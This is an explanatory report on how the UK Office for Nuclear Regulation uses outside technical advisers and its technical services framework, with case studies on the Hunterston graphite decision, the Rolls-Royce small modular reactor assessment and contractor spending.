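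A project assessment report brings the specialists' findings together. The Hunterston team included specialists in external hazards as well as the graphite, civil engineering and fault studies inspectors. Its work went through several levels of review, and the reviewers included the heads of the technical specialisms, a superintending inspector and the deputy chief nuclear inspector (ONR, 2019). They could compare how cautious the specialists had been and check that no issue had been missed because it lay between two disciplines.

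ONR gave permission in August 2019, about ten months after the reactor shut down. The permission allowed operation only up to the 16.025 terawatt-days that EDF had requested (Dalton, 2019, *Hunterston Graphite Cracks / UK's Regulator Says Reactor B-2 Can Restart*). To go beyond that, EDF would need to submit another case, by which time it would know more about the core.

ONR can refuse permission, and a reactor may also stay shut for a long time while the licensee works on an acceptable safety case. Reactor 3 at Hunterston B was still out of service when ONR considered EDF's 2020 proposal to run it for about six months. ONR later allowed both of the station's reactors to run for a final period of about six months each, according to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation*.

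ONR's specialists made the same kind of assessment after EDF found a single keyway crack at Heysham 2. EDF needed a new safety case for the reactors there and at Torness, and the specialists judged it adequate before ONR agreed to a restart. Eight AGRs at four stations were still generating in 2025, according to DESNZ's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), and EDF expects to close them between 2027 and 2030.

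### What the outside advisers did

ONR's inspectors made the judgements at Hunterston, but they drew on experts from other organisations:

| Who | Part in the Reactor 4 decision |
|---|---|
| ONR's graphite inspector | Attended the inspection of Reactor 3, assessed EDF's case and made a recommendation |
| ONR's civil engineering inspector | Assessed EDF's revised earthquake analysis |
| ONR's fault studies inspector | Considered the effects on fuel and cooling |
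| Health and Safety Laboratory, part of HSE | Statistical expertise |
| Universities of Manchester and Birmingham | Expertise in analysis and materials |
| Graphite Technical Advisory Committee | Advice from a standing panel of independent experts |

The advisers helped ONR develop ways of modelling graphite that did not depend on EDF's methods. EDF and its contractors ran the computer program that forecast the cracking, and an inspector who had only that program could test its assumptions but might miss a flaw in its basic approach. The inspectors also met the advisers regularly to discuss current graphite problems.

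Few people understand irradiated graphite, and ONR would struggle to keep enough statisticians, materials scientists and modellers busy on that subject alone. Outside advice gave it a wider range of knowledge. Its own inspectors had followed the cores for years, knew which of EDF's predictions had failed, and could decide how much uncertainty was acceptable for four months.

### The complaint that decisions are disproportionate

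*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) argues that regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. It says that individual inspectors, or the experts they hire, may concentrate on a small detail without considering the effect on the project, and that too few disputes over such details reach senior managers. Fingleton attributes this to a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". An inspector who accepts a bad design may share the blame for an accident, but the company and its customers pay for any unnecessary safety feature the inspector requires.

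The Review's most striking example is the assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design put the pool for used fuel on the reactor's operating deck, as is normal for this type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor where operators may not lift certain loads more than 30 centimetres. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after the argument had taken considerable time and money.

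A second complaint is that companies often read the SAPs and TAGs as requirements, because following them seems easier than defending a different solution. When a company adds a feature to satisfy ONR, that feature can become good practice for the next plant, and standards rise even if the risk has not changed.

The numerical targets in the SAPs show how this happens. Each target has a basic safety level, which a new plant should at least meet, and a stricter basic safety objective. Once a plant meets the objective, ONR does not normally consider further examination a good use of its time. For members of the public, ONR derived the yearly dose objective by dividing a risk of death that HSE regards as broadly acceptable by the estimated risk from radiation:

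1 in 1,000,000 ÷ 5% per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

This is a fiftieth of the legal limit of 1 millisievert. The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very small doses, but the International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against using such doses to estimate numbers of deaths. Defenders of the objective reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop. But a company's legal duty does not end there, and the word "objective" encourages designers to aim for it.

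As a remedy, Fingleton proposes that a minister direct ONR, under section 92 of the Energy Act, to treat broadly acceptable risks as already ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. A company could then stop at the same point as the inspector. The direction would also settle in advance many arguments that inspectors now judge case by case.

Outsiders cannot easily check the Review's case studies or tell how common such disputes are, because Fingleton did not directly reference the submissions behind them, to protect the people who spoke to the taskforce. Some examples also suggest that companies contributed to the problems as much as ONR did. One company avoided modular manufacturing because it assumed that the regulator would object, but the regulator said that nobody had asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, successfully argued for less demanding earthquake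 protection on a new facility, which saved about £94 million and nine months.

The Hunterston decision does not fit the criticism well. The inspector accepted approximate methods because the run was short, and asked for better ones only if EDF wanted to continue. The caution about debris was a response to damage that EDF had found. Disproportion is easier to see when inspectors borrow a rule from a different reactor, as in the argument over lifting, than when they are dealing with a new kind of damage. Hunterston is only one case, though, and is weak evidence of how inspectors treat new designs.

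### ONR's reply

ONR (2025) welcomed the Review and said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while maintaining rigorous standards. Its statement did not discuss the individual cases. ONR partly accepted the criticism in its accounts, where it marked its work on targeting inspections by risk as unfinished because the taskforce's feedback showed it had more to do.

ONR had already withdrawn 98 specifications and approvals from old Magnox power stations, where ordinary industrial accidents are now a greater danger than nuclear ones. It had also used artificial intelligence to simplify its guides for inspectors, cutting their length by an average of 36%. Shorter guides will be easier to use, but their length is not evidence that inspectors now make more proportionate decisions.

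ONR has also met senior executives from site operators, who committed to simpler safety cases. It expects new methods to be fully in use by mid-2027, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). Revising the SAPs is taking longer than planned. ONR (2025) first aimed to publish them in summer 2026, and the Review asked for revised guidance by June. ONR decided to wait for a government panel on how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and its consultation on the SAPs ran from 27 July to 18 September, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026).

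### The risk of losing expertise

Proportionate decisions also depend on experience. Fingleton argues that a shortage of qualified and experienced people in both companies and regulators leads to excessive caution. Where an inspector who knows the subject well could say that a weakness does not matter, a less confident one has reason to ask for another calculation.

ONR lists a lack of workforce capability among its strategic risks, since this could prevent it from regulating efficiently and effectively. It judged this risk stable during 2025/26. To reduce it, ONR is assessing its managers' skills and improving its plans for replacing senior staff, but by the end of the year it had not finished those plans or its review of training needs. Its headcount also fell from 699 to 679, partly through planned reductions.

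The register lists the loss of critical knowledge as a separate risk. ONR has had no central store for its staff's knowledge and has used inconsistent methods to record and share it. It completed a study of the problem during the year and is moving its records to a new system.

AGR graphite shows why this is difficult. Written reports record an inspector's conclusions, but less of the experience the inspector used to judge which of EDF's forecasts to trust. No foreign regulator has dealt with ageing AGRs, so ONR cannot hire replacements from one. Demand for this knowledge will fall as the last stations close, but some of it may be useful for the high-temperature gas reactors ONR has begun to review, which also contain graphite. ONR is starting to forecast its long-term staffing needs, beginning with operational inspection, so forecasts for scarce technical disciplines may come later.

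## How the technical services framework selects suppliers and orders work

ONR buys most of its outside technical help through its technical services framework, a standing agreement with preselected suppliers. ONR's *New Technical Services Framework* says the framework is needed because demand on ONR's staff is growing and because ONR needs niche skills that it does not keep in-house, including specialist software and modelling.

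### How a framework works

A public body that wants to place a large contract normally has to advertise it, wait for bids and score them. ONR's 2026 competition took five and a half months from tender notice to award (Cabinet Office, 2026). An inspector who needs a calculation checked before a licensee pours concrete cannot wait that long. A framework lets ONR run this process once. Firms compete to join by submitting their rates and evidence of their expertise, and the winners agree to common terms. ONR then orders each piece of work from one of them under a call-off contract, which may be as small as a training course.

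A place on the framework does not entitle a supplier to any work. Energy, Safety and Risk Consultants (ESRC), owned by the American company Amentum, won one of three places for civil engineering in 2022. ONR (2026) disclosed in answer to a freedom of information request that it had placed nine orders in that field by December 2025, none of them with ESRC. In reactor physics, the German institute GRS had received four of the seven orders and 89% of the money.

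ONR also does not commit to spending a framework's published value. *Provision of a Technical Services Framework for the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022) estimated the framework's value at £18 million before VAT. With 11 of the framework's 48 months left, ONR had placed 40 orders worth about £7 million.

ONR also buys some technical work outside the framework, which ONR's *Technical Support Framework to be renewed* (2022) calls standalone procurement. For example, ONR ran a separate competition for independent research on how graphite bricks fracture. Specialists in that subject work mostly in universities, as the Hunterston case showed, so a framework of large consultancies might not reach them.

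### Three versions since 2018

ONR had 28 framework suppliers until October 2018. That November it replaced them with six, according to ONR's *New Technical Support Framework announced*, and it has kept the group small since.

| Start | Lots | Suppliers with a direct contract | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 2 | 6 | 4 years |
| November 2022 | 3 | 7 | 4 years |
| November 2026 | 4 | 9 | 3 years, extendable to 8 |

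ONR divides the framework into lots, each of which covers a group of technical disciplines and has its own suppliers. In 2018 there was one lot for reactor physics and fault studies and another for everything else. In 2022 ONR gave civil engineering and external hazards their own lot, and the engineering firms Arup and Mott MacDonald became direct suppliers. Arup had previously taken part as an ally of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and consulting company. In 2026 ONR separated digital technology and cyber security from the other specialist disciplines.

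GRS, TÜV SÜD, the engineering company Tractebel and the consultancy Frazer-Nash have held places in all three versions of the framework. Their long service is useful because a contractor that already knows ONR's assessment principles needs less supervision. It also means ONR has drawn on much the same few firms for eight years.

### Prime contractors and the firms behind them

Cutting the number of suppliers from 28 to six could have left ONR without some of the skills it needed, so in 2018 it introduced two tiers. Tier 1 firms, which ONR also calls prime contractors, had a direct contract with ONR. Tier 2 specialists worked for ONR through a Tier 1 firm. ONR expected this arrangement to let it start low-value work more quickly and still have access to the wider nuclear industry.

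The framework that began in 2022 had one tier for reactor physics and two tiers in the other lots, according to ONR's diagram *Technical Services Framework* (2022). In civil engineering, a pool of eight Tier 2 firms supported the three prime contractors, and in specialist engineering a pool of 45 supported the three. ONR's *Technical Services Framework (TSF) Supplier Contact Details* (2025) indicates that ONR sent its invitations only to the prime contractors. A specialist who wanted work had to approach one of them, according to ONR's supplier page, *Technical Services Framework*.

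Suppose ONR had a question about an unusual form of corrosion. It would invite the three prime contractors to bid, and one of them might find a metallurgist at a small firm, include that person's time in its price and take responsibility for the report. ONR would have one contract to manage and would not have to find the metallurgist itself. But a prime contractor can add a margin to the specialist's fee, and it has a financial reason to use its own staff even if an outsider knows more. Competition between the prime contractors limits both problems, as long as more than one bids.

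ONR appears to have dropped the formal tiers in the 2026 version. It does not mention them in its tender or award notices, and it appoints up to five suppliers directly to each lot. These suppliers will probably still use subcontractors, since few firms employ experts in all 11 disciplines of the largest lot. But special­ist suppliers from the old pools no longer have a recognised place, so they must persuade an appointed supplier to hire them or bid for their own place when the framework next reopens.

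### The 2026 lots and their suppliers

ONR began with an online event for suppliers in February 2026, which it announced in *Provision of a Technical Services Framework (TSF)* (2026). It published the tender on 30 April, took bids until 17 June and named the winners on 13 October. Losing bidders had until 23 October to challenge the result. ONR planned to sign the framework on 30 October and start it on 1 November.

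| Lot | Disciplines | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault analysis | Reactor core physics and fault studies; fuel design; probabilistic safety analysis | Bureau Veritas, ESRC, GRS, Tractebel, TÜV SÜD |
| 2. Civil engineering and external hazards | Civil engineering; external hazards | Arup, ESRC, Mott MacDonald, Tractebel |
| 3. Specialist engineering | Internal hazards; structural integrity; mechanical engineering; electrical engineering; chemistry; criticality; radiological protection and emergency planning; radioactive waste and decommissioning; human factors; leadership and management for safety, supply chain and quality; protective security | Bureau Veritas, ESRC, Frazer-Nash, Tractebel, TÜV SÜD |
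| 4. Digital technology and cyber security | Control and instrumentation; cyber security; digital engineering | ESRC, GRS, LA International, Mott MacDonald, TÜV SÜD |

Internal hazards are dangers that start inside the plant, such as a fire or a burst pipe. Criticality specialists work to prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions, for instance in a fuel store.

ONR moved fuel design and probabilistic safety analysis from the specialist engineering lot to the fault studies lot, which deals with many of the same accidents. It also added an entry for digital engineering and removed the 2022 entry for safeguards, though it may order "other specialist services" from the suppliers in any lot. ONR may also offer a job to the suppliers in several lots at once, so that they can combine. For example, checking a computerised shutdown system might need instrument engineers from Lot 4 and fault analysts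 from Lot 1.

### Eighty per cent for quality

Quality accounted for 80% of each bidder's score and price for 20%. ONR judged quality from technical answers, a presentation or interview, and social value, which in public procurement means wider benefits such as training and local jobs. It judged price from a schedule of rates because it could not ask for a total price for work it had not yet defined.

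This weighting gives price little influence. For example, if one bidder scores 80 out of 100 for quality and another scores 70, the first is 8 marks ahead after weighting. If ONR uses a common formula for price marks, the cheapest bidder receives all 20 and a bidder charging twice as much receives 10. The higher-quality bidder would then keep its lead unless its rates were more than two-thirds higher than its rival's.

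This preference is sensible for a regulator because if a contractor overlooks an error in a safety case, the consequences could cost far more than ONR saved on the contractor's rates. But good bidders may charge more if they know how little price counts. ONR can recover some of the extra cost by making suppliers compete for individual orders.

### Reopening the framework

The 2018 and 2022 versions of the framework each lasted four years. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, described four years as typical when it advertised its own framework. A firm that did not join ONR's framework in 2022 had to wait until 2026 for a direct contract with ONR.

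The new version is an open framework under procurement law. It has an initial term of three years and can run for eight, until October 2034. It reopens at the end of years 3 and 6, when current suppliers may stay on, leave or submit a revised bid. New firms may also bid, and ONR may replace a current supplier with a newcomer that scores higher.

The Procurement Act 2023 requires an open framework to reopen within its first three years and at least once more in the remaining five, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *Open Framework for Nuclear Technical Services*. ONR describes its framework's reopenings as being at its own discretion, but under these rules its choice is probably whether to continue the framework after 2029. If it does, it has to let other firms compete.

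ONR values the 2026 framework at £20 million before VAT, or £24 million with it. Over eight years, the pre-VAT value averages £2.5 million a year, close to the value of work ONR ordered between November 2022 and December 2025, about £2.3 million a year. If the estimate covers only the first three years, the average is £6.7 million a year, which would imply a large increase in contracted work.

### How many firms want the work

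Few firms applied to ONR's framework in 2022. Firms first completed a selection questionnaire, and ONR then invited the best of them to submit a full tender. It was ready to invite at least five firms for each lot, but only three applied for reactor physics, three for civil engineering and five for specialist engineering. It rejected two of the specialist engineering applicants, Nuclear Transport Solutions and Leonardo, on their questionnaires. Every firm that passed the questionnaire stage won a place.

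A tender that every bidder wins puts little pressure on prices. The firms may not have known how few rivals they had, and ONR could still have rejected a poor bid. But it had no spare candidates, so rejecting one of the three firms in reactor physics would have left it with two.

In 2026 ONR used a single-stage process open to any firm, and received more bids:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that bid | 9 | 16 |
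| Bids, counting each lot separately | 11 | 35 |
| Places awarded | 9 | 19 |
| Bids per place | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Of the 35 bids, eight were for Lot 1, nine for Lot 2, eight for Lot 3 and ten for Lot 4. The increase could be due to changes such as the simpler process, the larger number of places and the prospect of an eight-year term. New reactor projects may also have attracted firms to nuclear work.

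The group of suppliers changed little despite the larger number of bidders. All seven prime contractors from 2022 won places again, and some now cover more areas. Tractebel, previously confined to reactor physics, is now in three lots. Only Bureau Veritas, an inspection and certification company, and LA International, a computing consultancy, are new. The existing suppliers may have been the best candidates, or a score based mainly on quality may favour firms that can describe earlier work for ONR. The number of bids is consistent with both explanations.

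Lot 2 is another reason for caution about how many capable suppliers there are. It attracted nine bids, but ONR filled only four of the five places. ONR did not explain why in its award notice, but the other bidders may have fallen short of a minimum standard. If so, ONR considers fewer firms able to do nuclear civil engineering than are interested in it.

ONR marked the tender as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses, and three bid: Sanderson Watts for civil engineering, and Vistergy and VE3 for digital technology. But all nine successful firms are large. Under the 2022 version of the framework, smaller firms could at least join a Tier 2 pool.

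The gain for individual orders is clearest in reactor physics, where ONR can now approach five suppliers instead of three. Fewer may be available in practice, because a supplier that already works for the reactor's designer may have to decline the order.

### Three ways to place an order

ONR can choose a supplier for each order in three ways. It can invite expressions of interest, which normally means asking which suppliers are willing and available. It can request a quote for defined work. If it expects the work to cost more than £150,000 before VAT, it holds a mini-competition among the suppliers in the lot. The framework also lets ONR place some orders without a fresh competition.

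ONR's *FOI202512054* (2026) lists the 40 orders that ONR placed between November 2022 and December 2025. Twelve were above the £150,000 threshold, and they accounted for about two-thirds of the money. If this pattern continues, ONR will hold full competitions for most of its spending but place about seven orders in ten by quicker methods. This seems reasonable, since a mini-competition for a £25,000 literature review could cost the bidders a substantial part of what the winner would earn.

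ONR first gives suppliers a work order specification with the background, scope, deadlines and any constraints. Suppliers reply with their method, team, cost and delivery plan. Sometimes ONR does not know exactly what it will need. In 2019, when it was short of human factors specialists, ONR's *Provision of Human Factors Technical Support* sought up to 150 days of help over 18 months. ONR would write a separate specification for each task, and the contractor would start about four weeks later. Bidders had to name the people they would use and give their qualifications, so ONR could judge the individuals as well as the company.

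An order can outlast the framework under which ONR placed it. One order from 2024, for modelling work on an international research programme, runs until March 2029. ONR can also transfer unfinished work to a new framework. When the 2018 framework began, ONR moved the rest of a 2015 order, on severe accidents at Hinkley Point C, to the new agreement and its hourly rates.

### One order, from an inspector's need to an accepted report

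A 2019 order about contaminated land shows the whole process. Old leaks and spills have left radioactive material in the land on some nuclear sites, and inspectors have to judge whether a licensee's clean-up plan meets the ALARP test. New clean-up methods were appearing, and ONR recognised that it did not fully understand how they would work on a nuclear site. It considered this a risk to its judgements, so it opened a research project.

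ONR's staff first wrote their own review of the available techniques. ONR then hired TÜV SÜD's nuclear consultancy to find gaps in it. The consultants finished in March 2019 and made 26 recommendations, which they rated high, medium or low priority.

ONR considered each recommendation before it ordered any more work. It agreed with 18 of the ratings and changed seven, lowering most of them. It proposed dropping the remaining recommendation, to study the waste that chemical treatments produce, because the discussion could become too detailed and the answer would differ from site to site. The consultants had emphasised common techniques, but ONR also asked for coverage of new ones because inspectors knew less about them.

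ONR then wrote the specification for a full report and proposed to give the work directly to the same consultants under the 2018 framework. Their knowledge of the subject would save time, but they had recommended the work ONR would now pay them for, and there would be no competing bids to compare with their price. The main safeguard against unnecessary work was ONR's line-by-line review of the recommendations. That review depended on ONR being an intelligent customer, which here meant having staff who knew enough about land remediation to disagree with the consultants.

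The specification set the following timetable:

| Stage | What ONR required |
|---|---|
| Start | A face-to-face meeting with the consultants |
| Two weeks later | An outline of how they would do the work |
| On a date to be agreed | A first draft for comment |
| Every month | A progress meeting |
| Six months after the start | The final document |

ONR's own specialists in nuclear liabilities, the field that includes decommissioning and waste, would check each draft, and the consultants had to respond to their comments. The report would not be complete until ONR confirmed it was satisfied. The consultants' price had to cover revisions and follow-up questions, so they would bear much of the cost of a weak first draft.

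If a contractor is assessing a particular safety case, ONR may also let the licensee check the contractor's reports for factual errors. ONR planned to do this for an order on the concrete structures at Hinkley Point C, according to its *Provision of technical support in the closure of regulatory issues*. The land report dealt with techniques in general, so no single licensee had to check it.

ONR intended to turn the finished report into guidance for its inspectors. An inspector assessing a licensee's clean-up plan could use it to identify alternatives that the licensee had not considered. The inspector would still make the judgement on the plan, as the ONR guide *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) explains.

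## What contractors do for ONR, what they cost and when staff do the work instead

ONR pays contractors for work as varied as a hydrogen safety course and two years of reactor modelling. By 1 December 2025 it had placed 40 call-off contracts under the 2022 version of the technical services framework, worth £8.39 million with VAT, according to figures ONR released under freedom of information law. Before VAT, half of the contracts were worth less than about £104,000 each, and the largest, at £1.56 million, made up 22% of the total.

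The list of orders from ONR gives each one's title, supplier, value and dates. Going by the titles, they divide as follows, with all values before VAT:

| Purpose | Orders | Value | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory analysis | 2 | £1.78m | 25% | GRS: accident calculations for the Rolls-Royce reactor, £1,564,731; pipe-break calculations for Hinkley Point C, £212,878 |
| Extra assessment capacity | 16 | £2.88m | 41% | Arup: civil engineering for the Rolls-Royce reactor, £705,781; Frazer-Nash: human factors support, £207,819 |
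| Research | 12 | £1.19m | 17% | Frazer-Nash: modelling for an international experiment, £202,090; Arup: earthquake isolation, £116,550 |
| Guidance | 4 | £0.60m | 9% | TÜV SÜD: how to regulate digital technology, £357,720; use of electronic procedures, £68,339 |
| Training | 6 | £0.58m | 8% | TÜV SÜD: security courses for industry, £283,401; Frazer-Nash: hydrogen safety, £21,750 |
| Total | 40 | £7.03m | 100% | |

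Some orders could go in either of two groups. If the advice on digital technology counted as research, for example, research would rise to 22% and guidance would fall below 4%. About two-thirds of the money would still pay for help with assessments and inspections.

### The Rolls-Royce small modular reactor

Nearly half of the money went on one reactor. The Rolls-Royce design is a pressurised water reactor with an output of 470 megawatts, and its builders would make most of it in factories and assemble it on site. Seven orders name it:

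| Work | Contractor | Value before VAT | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering, step 2 | Arup | £281,916 | September 2023 to June 2024 |
| Significance of modular construction | ESRC | £140,542 | October 2023 to June 2024 |
| Confirmatory safety analysis | GRS | £1,564,731 | May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Civil engineering, step 3 | Arup | £705,781 | January 2025 to October 2026 |
| Structural integrity | Frazer-Nash | £225,793 | February 2025 to May 2026 |
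| Chemistry and ageing of materials | ESRC | £79,946 | September 2025 to June 2026 |
| Probabilistic safety analysis, step 3 | GRS | £274,972 | October 2025 to August 2026 |

These seven orders total £3.27 million, or 47% of the value of everything ONR ordered. An eighth order, £150,482 for GRS to review the checking of computer codes, is probably part of the same assessment. Including it would bring the share to 49%.

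ONR placed much smaller orders for the other two designs on the list, worth £402,000 for GE Vernova Hitachi's reactor and £86,000 for Holtec's, and took both only as far as step 2. The detailed assessment in step 3 accounts for £2.85 million of the £3.27 million spent on the Rolls-Royce design. ONR expected that step to last 29 months and finish in December 2026, so all the contractors were due to finish their work before ONR reached its decision.

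Contractors are still a small part of the cost of an assessment. The step 3 orders, spread over 29 months, come to about £1.2 million a year. ONR's income from design assessments in 2025/26 was £18.1 million, most of which probably paid for its own staff and running costs.

### How GRS checks the accident calculations

Nobody can test a full-scale reactor accident, so Rolls-Royce SMR, the company requesting the assessment, predicts accidents with computer codes. Its main codes for the behaviour of water and steam are RELAP5-3D, VIPRE-01 and GOTHIC, according to ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Fault Studies* (2024). By then the company had analysed seven groups of faults, including large pipe breaks, a loss of both grid and standby power, and a burst steam generator tube.

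Confirmatory analysis independently repeats part of this work. The contractor normally builds its own model of the plant from design data such as pipe sizes, water volumes and the settings that trigger safety systems. It then simulates selected faults under pessimistic assumptions. Rolls-Royce SMR, for example, assumed that only one of the three trains of its passive cooling system would work. The contractor compares its results with the company's and looks for the cause of any large difference.

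Suppose the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 1,200°C, and the company predicts a peak of 900°C. A contractor's result of 920°C would give the inspector good reason to trust the prediction. If the contractor gets 1,100°C instead, the reactor still meets the limit, but with only a third of the predicted margin, and one of the models may contain a mistake. The inspector can then ask the company about the assumption behind the difference.

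Agreement between the two calculations is stronger evidence when they are more independent of each other. If both teams use the same code, a comparison can reveal a wrong input or a poor modelling choice, but an error in the code itself would affect both results. The fault studies inspector planned to commission independent analysis with third-party codes for step 3, but did not specify which. GRS develops its own code for this type of accident, ATHLET, so it can offer a more independent check than a consultancy that runs RELAP5-3D.

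Two different codes may share a gap in the underlying physics. The Rolls-Royce reactor relies heavily on passive cooling, which works without pumps. The company plans to build test rigs to check how well its codes predict this cooling, but the results will not arrive during GDA. Until they do, a second calculation can make ONR more confident that the company has modelled the plant correctly, but it cannot replace the missing measurements.

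A safety margin that depends on the company refining its own model is a good candidate for an independent calculation, and this design has an example. Other civil pressurised water reactors dissolve boron in the coolant to help control the chain reaction, but this one does not in normal operation. Its control rods therefore spend much of their time deep in the core, and if one shot out, power would rise very sharply. The company calculated that fuel temperatures would stay within limits, but that some fuel might fail in a few cases starting from half power. The inspector expected a more detailed model to show a better margin and was content to wait for it.

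The inspector also hired a contractor, probably GRS, to review how Rolls-Royce SMR was validating its codes. The review was due to finish in April 2024, but the contractor had not reported its conclusions when the inspector's report came out in June. The inspector relied on regular progress meetings instead, and was confident that no significant problem had emerged. Relying on these meetings was reasonable for step 2, which looks for fundamental flaws, but they would be a weaker basis for final acceptance of the design.

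The main GRS order, worth £1.56 million, would cover roughly 2,050 days of work at about £764 a day before VAT, the average rate for a mid-grade reactor physics specialist. That is equivalent to four or five people working full time for two years.

### What ONR did with Arup's advice

Arup wrote two reports under its step 2 order, one on civil engineering in general and one on aircraft impact. Its engineers reviewed the company's documents, took part in technical workshops and helped raise formal queries. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Civil Engineering* (2024) cites the two reports repeatedly, so readers can see which of the inspector's conclusions drew on them.

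Rolls-Royce SMR had designed its reactor for six types of ground, from stiff clay to strong rock, and said the reactor could go on any of the sites in a government list. One of Arup's findings was that the six types did not cover all of those sites. Arup advised that a developer might have to change the design or construction significantly to suit a real location. The inspector asked for more information about sites on very hard rock, and the external hazards inspector took up the same problem.

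Arup also found gaps in the method for predicting how the foundations would respond to an earthquake. Soil becomes less stiff when it shakes hard, and the company had not fully explained how its method would allow for this. Arup found no serious departure from good practice in the company's approach to checking structural models, but wanted more detail, including how the company would verify the software scripts it had written itself. The inspector carried these points forward for the company to resolve in step 3.

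The inspector relied more heavily on Arup when assessing aircraft impact. Arup's advice provided much of the knowledge behind the inspector's decision to accept the planned computer modelling of a crash and the approach to openings in the reactor's concrete shield.

Other findings in the report do not refer to Arup. The inspector noticed that one building had a lower earthquake rating than the company's own rules required. The company also appeared to assume that it could remove a steam generator through the roof of the concrete shield, but had shown no provision for doing so. One of its documents required the steel frames of the reactor's modules to survive a four-hour fire, while another placed that requirement on the surrounding walls instead. Finding such inconsistencies requires someone who knows the whole safety case, and an inspector who works with colleagues in other disciplines is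 well placed to do it.

The inspector concluded that the design had no fundamental shortfall, and ONR then hired Arup again for step 3 at two and a half times the price. At the average mid-grade rate, each order would pay for about two full-time engineers, so the higher price seems to reflect a longer job (22 months instead of nine) rather than a larger team.

### Extra people for inspections and assessments

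Some contractors temporarily join ONR's team and do a specialist inspector's work under supervision. In 2019, for example, ONR hired Frazer-Nash to cover its shortage of human factors specialists, in an order worth £183,354, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2020).

The specialists could help inspect a site's training, operating instructions or supervision, and could examine particular systems such as a fuelling machine. An ONR inspector had to accompany them on site. They gave their evidence orally and in writing, and ONR used it to support its inspection ratings. Frazer-Nash did similar work in another discipline. Under an order worth £127,249, it reviewed whether a company had used modern standards to evaluate the external hazards at a proposed reactor site (Contracts Finder, 2020).

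ONR tried to reduce its need for human factors contractors. In 2023 it paid Frazer-Nash £94,672 to coach ONR's inspectors and help with technical reviews. But in June 2024, less than three months after that order ended, ONR bought another £207,819 of human factors support, which runs until March 2027. Help that ONR bought in 2019 to cover a shortage has become a regular expense, possibly because demand grew faster than ONR could train people.

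Other orders met clearly temporary needs. ONR paid TÜV SÜD £137,267 for a cyber security specialist to work in the team assessing GE Vernova Hitachi's reactor. The order ended on 11 December 2025, the day ONR published its step 2 statement on the design. ONR also hired an engineer from Mott MacDonald for £27,700 to help inspectors observe earthquake surveys at EDF's power stations. The job required a particular certificate, and ONR would have little reason to employ someone with that certificate all year.

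### Research, guidance and training

Research that ONR commissions can affect every later assessment. In 2023 ONR paid Mott MacDonald £104,000 to study what kind of aircraft impact a reactor should have to withstand. In November that year it sent Rolls-Royce SMR revised expectations on deliberate aircraft crashes, which it said followed recent research, probably this study. The company proposed its own definition of the threat, and ONR's civil engineering inspector, advised by Arup, judged that this definition met the expectations. Mott MacDonald therefore seems to have helped define the standard that Arup helped ONR apply.

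Arup's own research on earthquake isolation was useful in the same assessment. Rolls-Royce SMR proposes to stand the reactor buildings on about 480 rubber bearings, which would reduce the sideways shaking that reaches them. Such bearings are common in ordinary buildings, but no British nuclear power station has used them. ONR commissioned the research for £116,550 before step 2 began, and the civil engineering inspector later cited it.

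Much of the guidance work concerns digital technology. TÜV SÜD's £357,720 order for advice on regulating digital tools is the third largest of the 40. It also won two orders, of about £104,000 and £103,000, on artificial intelligence in the nuclear industry. ONR is therefore relying mainly on one supplier while it works out its approach to a new subject. That supplier may influence future decisions more than a contractor that reviews a single design, because inspectors will apply that approach to many sites.

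About £461,000 of the £577,000 in training orders, or 80%, went on training for the nuclear industry rather than for ONR's inspectors. ONR reported that two firms, Global Nuclear Security Partners and Ubique Risk Management, designed a set of security courses, and that teaching began in May 2026. Neither firm has a direct contract on the framework. They probably worked through TÜV SÜD, whose £283,401 order for security training ended on the same day as the design phase.

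Three more of the training orders, worth £177,000, paid Frazer-Nash to act as an "intelligent customer" while the industry developed a training programme in human factors. ONR normally relies on its own staff to be the intelligent customer, able to judge contractors' work. The consequences for safety are small because the project was about training, not a reactor. But if ONR did the same for a safety assessment, its staff would have to trust one contractor's opinion of another's work.

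### Laboratories and universities

ONR gets some of its scientific advice from outside the framework. At Hunterston, for instance, it took advice from the Health and Safety Laboratory, the universities of Manchester and Birmingham, and its standing panel of graphite experts.

Universities suit questions that take years to answer and that few companies would pay to study. Consultancies are usually more useful when ONR needs ten documents reviewed by a fixed date. The Health and Safety Laboratory has the advantage of belonging to another regulator, so it does not depend on reactor designers for income in the way an engineering consultancy may.

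ONR's accounts have a separate line for external research and support, which came to £2.6 million in 2025/26. The accounts do not name the recipients, so it is unclear how much went to laboratories and universities and how much to consultancies.

### Five years of spending

Spending on staff rose steadily over the five years to March 2026, while technical support fell sharply and then recovered:

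| £ million | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60.5 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| Technical support | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| External research and support | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| All operating spending | 84.4 | 88.4 | 98.9 | 101.1 | 103.4 |

In the latest year ONR spent £21 on its own staff for every £1 on technical support. Technical support and external research together made up only 6% of operating spending. Over the five years, ONR spent more on external research (£13.2 million) than on technical support (£11.0 million).

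Design assessments probably explain most of the fall and recovery. ONR finished assessing a Chinese design, the UK HPR1000, in February 2022. It spent the next 12 months on step 1 of the Rolls-Royce assessment, which was mainly preparation, and spending on technical support dropped to £1.0 million. Spending began to rise when detailed work on the Rolls-Royce design started in 2024.

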